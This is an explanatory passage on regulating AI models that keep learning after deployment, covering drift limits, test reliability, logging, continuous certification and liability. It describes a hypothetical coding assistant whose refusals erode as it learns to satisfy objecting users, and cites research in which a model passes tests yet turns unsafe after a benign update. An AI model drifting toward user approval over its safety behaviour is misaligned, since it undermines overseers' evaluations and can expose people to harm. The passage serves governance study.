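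Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators could look downstream, at each user's copy, or upstream, at how developers allow models to change. The FDA's plans are an example of the upstream approach. Examining individual copies would reveal more, but it could require constant monitoring of how people use them, which raises privacy concerns. He stresses that all this is speculative, since continual learning in general-purpose models may never arrive or may turn out harmless.

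### When a product changes several times a day

Some products already change far more often than Fibresolve. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, updates the model behind its Tab feature multiple times a day. Everyone who uses Tab can still get the same model, so Cursor can test each version before release, as Datawizz does with the specialised models it retrains.

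More bad versions get through the same test when a company releases updates more often, however. Suppose a company releases three updates a day, about 1,100 a year, and uses a test like Fibresolve's, which wrongly passes a version at the edge of the margin 5% of the time. If one update in ten is that bad, about 110 bad versions a year reach the test and five or six pass. Later updates may repair the damage or add to it. With one update a year, a bad version would pass about once in 200 years on average.

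Reusing test cases also makes scores less reliable, because a company that picks each new version partly for its score on the same 300 cases will gradually favour versions that happen to suit them. Fibresolve's maker could reuse its 300 patients once with little risk, but after 1,000 releases, scores on those patients would mean much less. The company would need a supply of fresh cases and a fixed old version to compare against.

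A regulator couldn't review 1,100 applications a year for one product, but it could approve the test procedure and later inspect a random sample of releases. A change control plan works in roughly this way.

### Drift limits, logs and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain why rules would have to change for general-purpose models that keep learning. CodeBot sometimes refuses to explain a security flaw, and the user objects that they test systems for a living. Most users who say this are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually learn to answer whenever someone objects. After six months, the original report on its refusals is no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked the model.

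The essay proposes four kinds of rule and says that none is fully developed. One is the drift limit discussed earlier. A regulator would probably have to limit changes in behaviour, such as refusals, rather than how far the weights move.

A limit on a model's behaviour has to be checked with enough test questions, or random variation in the scores will trigger it. Suppose a model steadily refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a new evaluation is required whenever a daily test on fresh questions gives 93% or less. Chance alone would trigger an evaluation about once a week with 200 questions per test, but only about once a year with 1,000. Changes made by transient adapters don't accumulate from day to day, so the limit would have to apply to each adaptation or to the average over a day's variants.

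Another proposal would require developers to keep detailed logs of what a model learned in use, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. The logs described for replay would meet this requirement, but the rule would also have to specify who may read them, since they contain users' data.

The essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that hold its safety behaviour. TTT-E2E, which keeps most of its layers fixed, has a rough version of this design. But a fixed layer's effect on the answer depends on the layers around it, and the research on safety training described earlier suggests a clean separation may not be possible. A regulator that required the separation today would have no reliable way to check that it worked. Keeping a whole base model as a fallback is cruder, but the provider can test it.

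The last proposal, continuous certification, would let regulators watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. This goes much further than the FDA's approach, which normally leaves the maker to document each change made under an authorised plan, without FDA review. The tests would have to run on frozen copies so that the model couldn't learn from them.

The arrangement for medicines is less demanding. After approving a drug, regulators collect reports of side effects and look for patterns, without monitoring every patient. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest similar tracking for deployed AI systems, alongside their trajectory tests. They accept that their recommendations are voluntary and that some developers will ignore them, and they leave the connection to regulation for later work.

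The essay's most practical idea may be that an evaluation report should state how long it remains valid. If evaluators followed 300 copies of a persistent system through 100 sessions each, the report would stop being valid for any copy that reached its 101st session. For a system with transient adapters, the report could stay valid until the developer changed the base model or the learning rule, or users began submitting very different material.

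### Who should be liable?

When a model that changes through use causes harm, several parties may have contributed. Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months, and what it learns from the agent's work leads it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent causes the change but doesn't intend it and has little ability to notice it. The developer understands models best but no longer controls this one.

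A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argues that an AI developer should have to build safeguards that survive later learning, and that its liability should end there. Whoever deploys a learning model would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for any harm it caused regardless of the precautions they took. The column compares this to electricity law. Bad wiring in early electrified homes caused shocks and fires, but the law came to hold the supplier responsible only as far as the meter. The columnist, a lawyer, expects the threat of heavy liability to make firms careful about using learning models at all.

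The rule would give deployers a strong reason to demand test results from developers, and victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Wilf-Townsend's points about knowledge and money count against it, because deployers usually understand the models less well than developers do. Some also couldn't afford to pay for serious harm, so liability would do little to restrain them.

In an adapting system, it is also hard to draw the line between the provider's responsibility and the customer's. On a service like Tinker, the customer chooses the training data, learning rate and number of steps, so it is reasonable to place much of the responsibility on the customer. In a product that adapts to each query, the user supplies only a document and the provider runs the learning rule on its own computers, so the provider controls nearly everything.

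Bakman and colleagues show that a base model can pass every test a customer can run on its answers and still become unsafe after one harmless update, a problem the column doesn't address. The fault would then lie in weights the customer couldn't inspect, so strict liability for deployers would make the customer pay unless the law let them recover the cost from the developer. To recover it, the customer would need evidence of which update caused the harm, and the provider of a hosted service usually holds that evidence.
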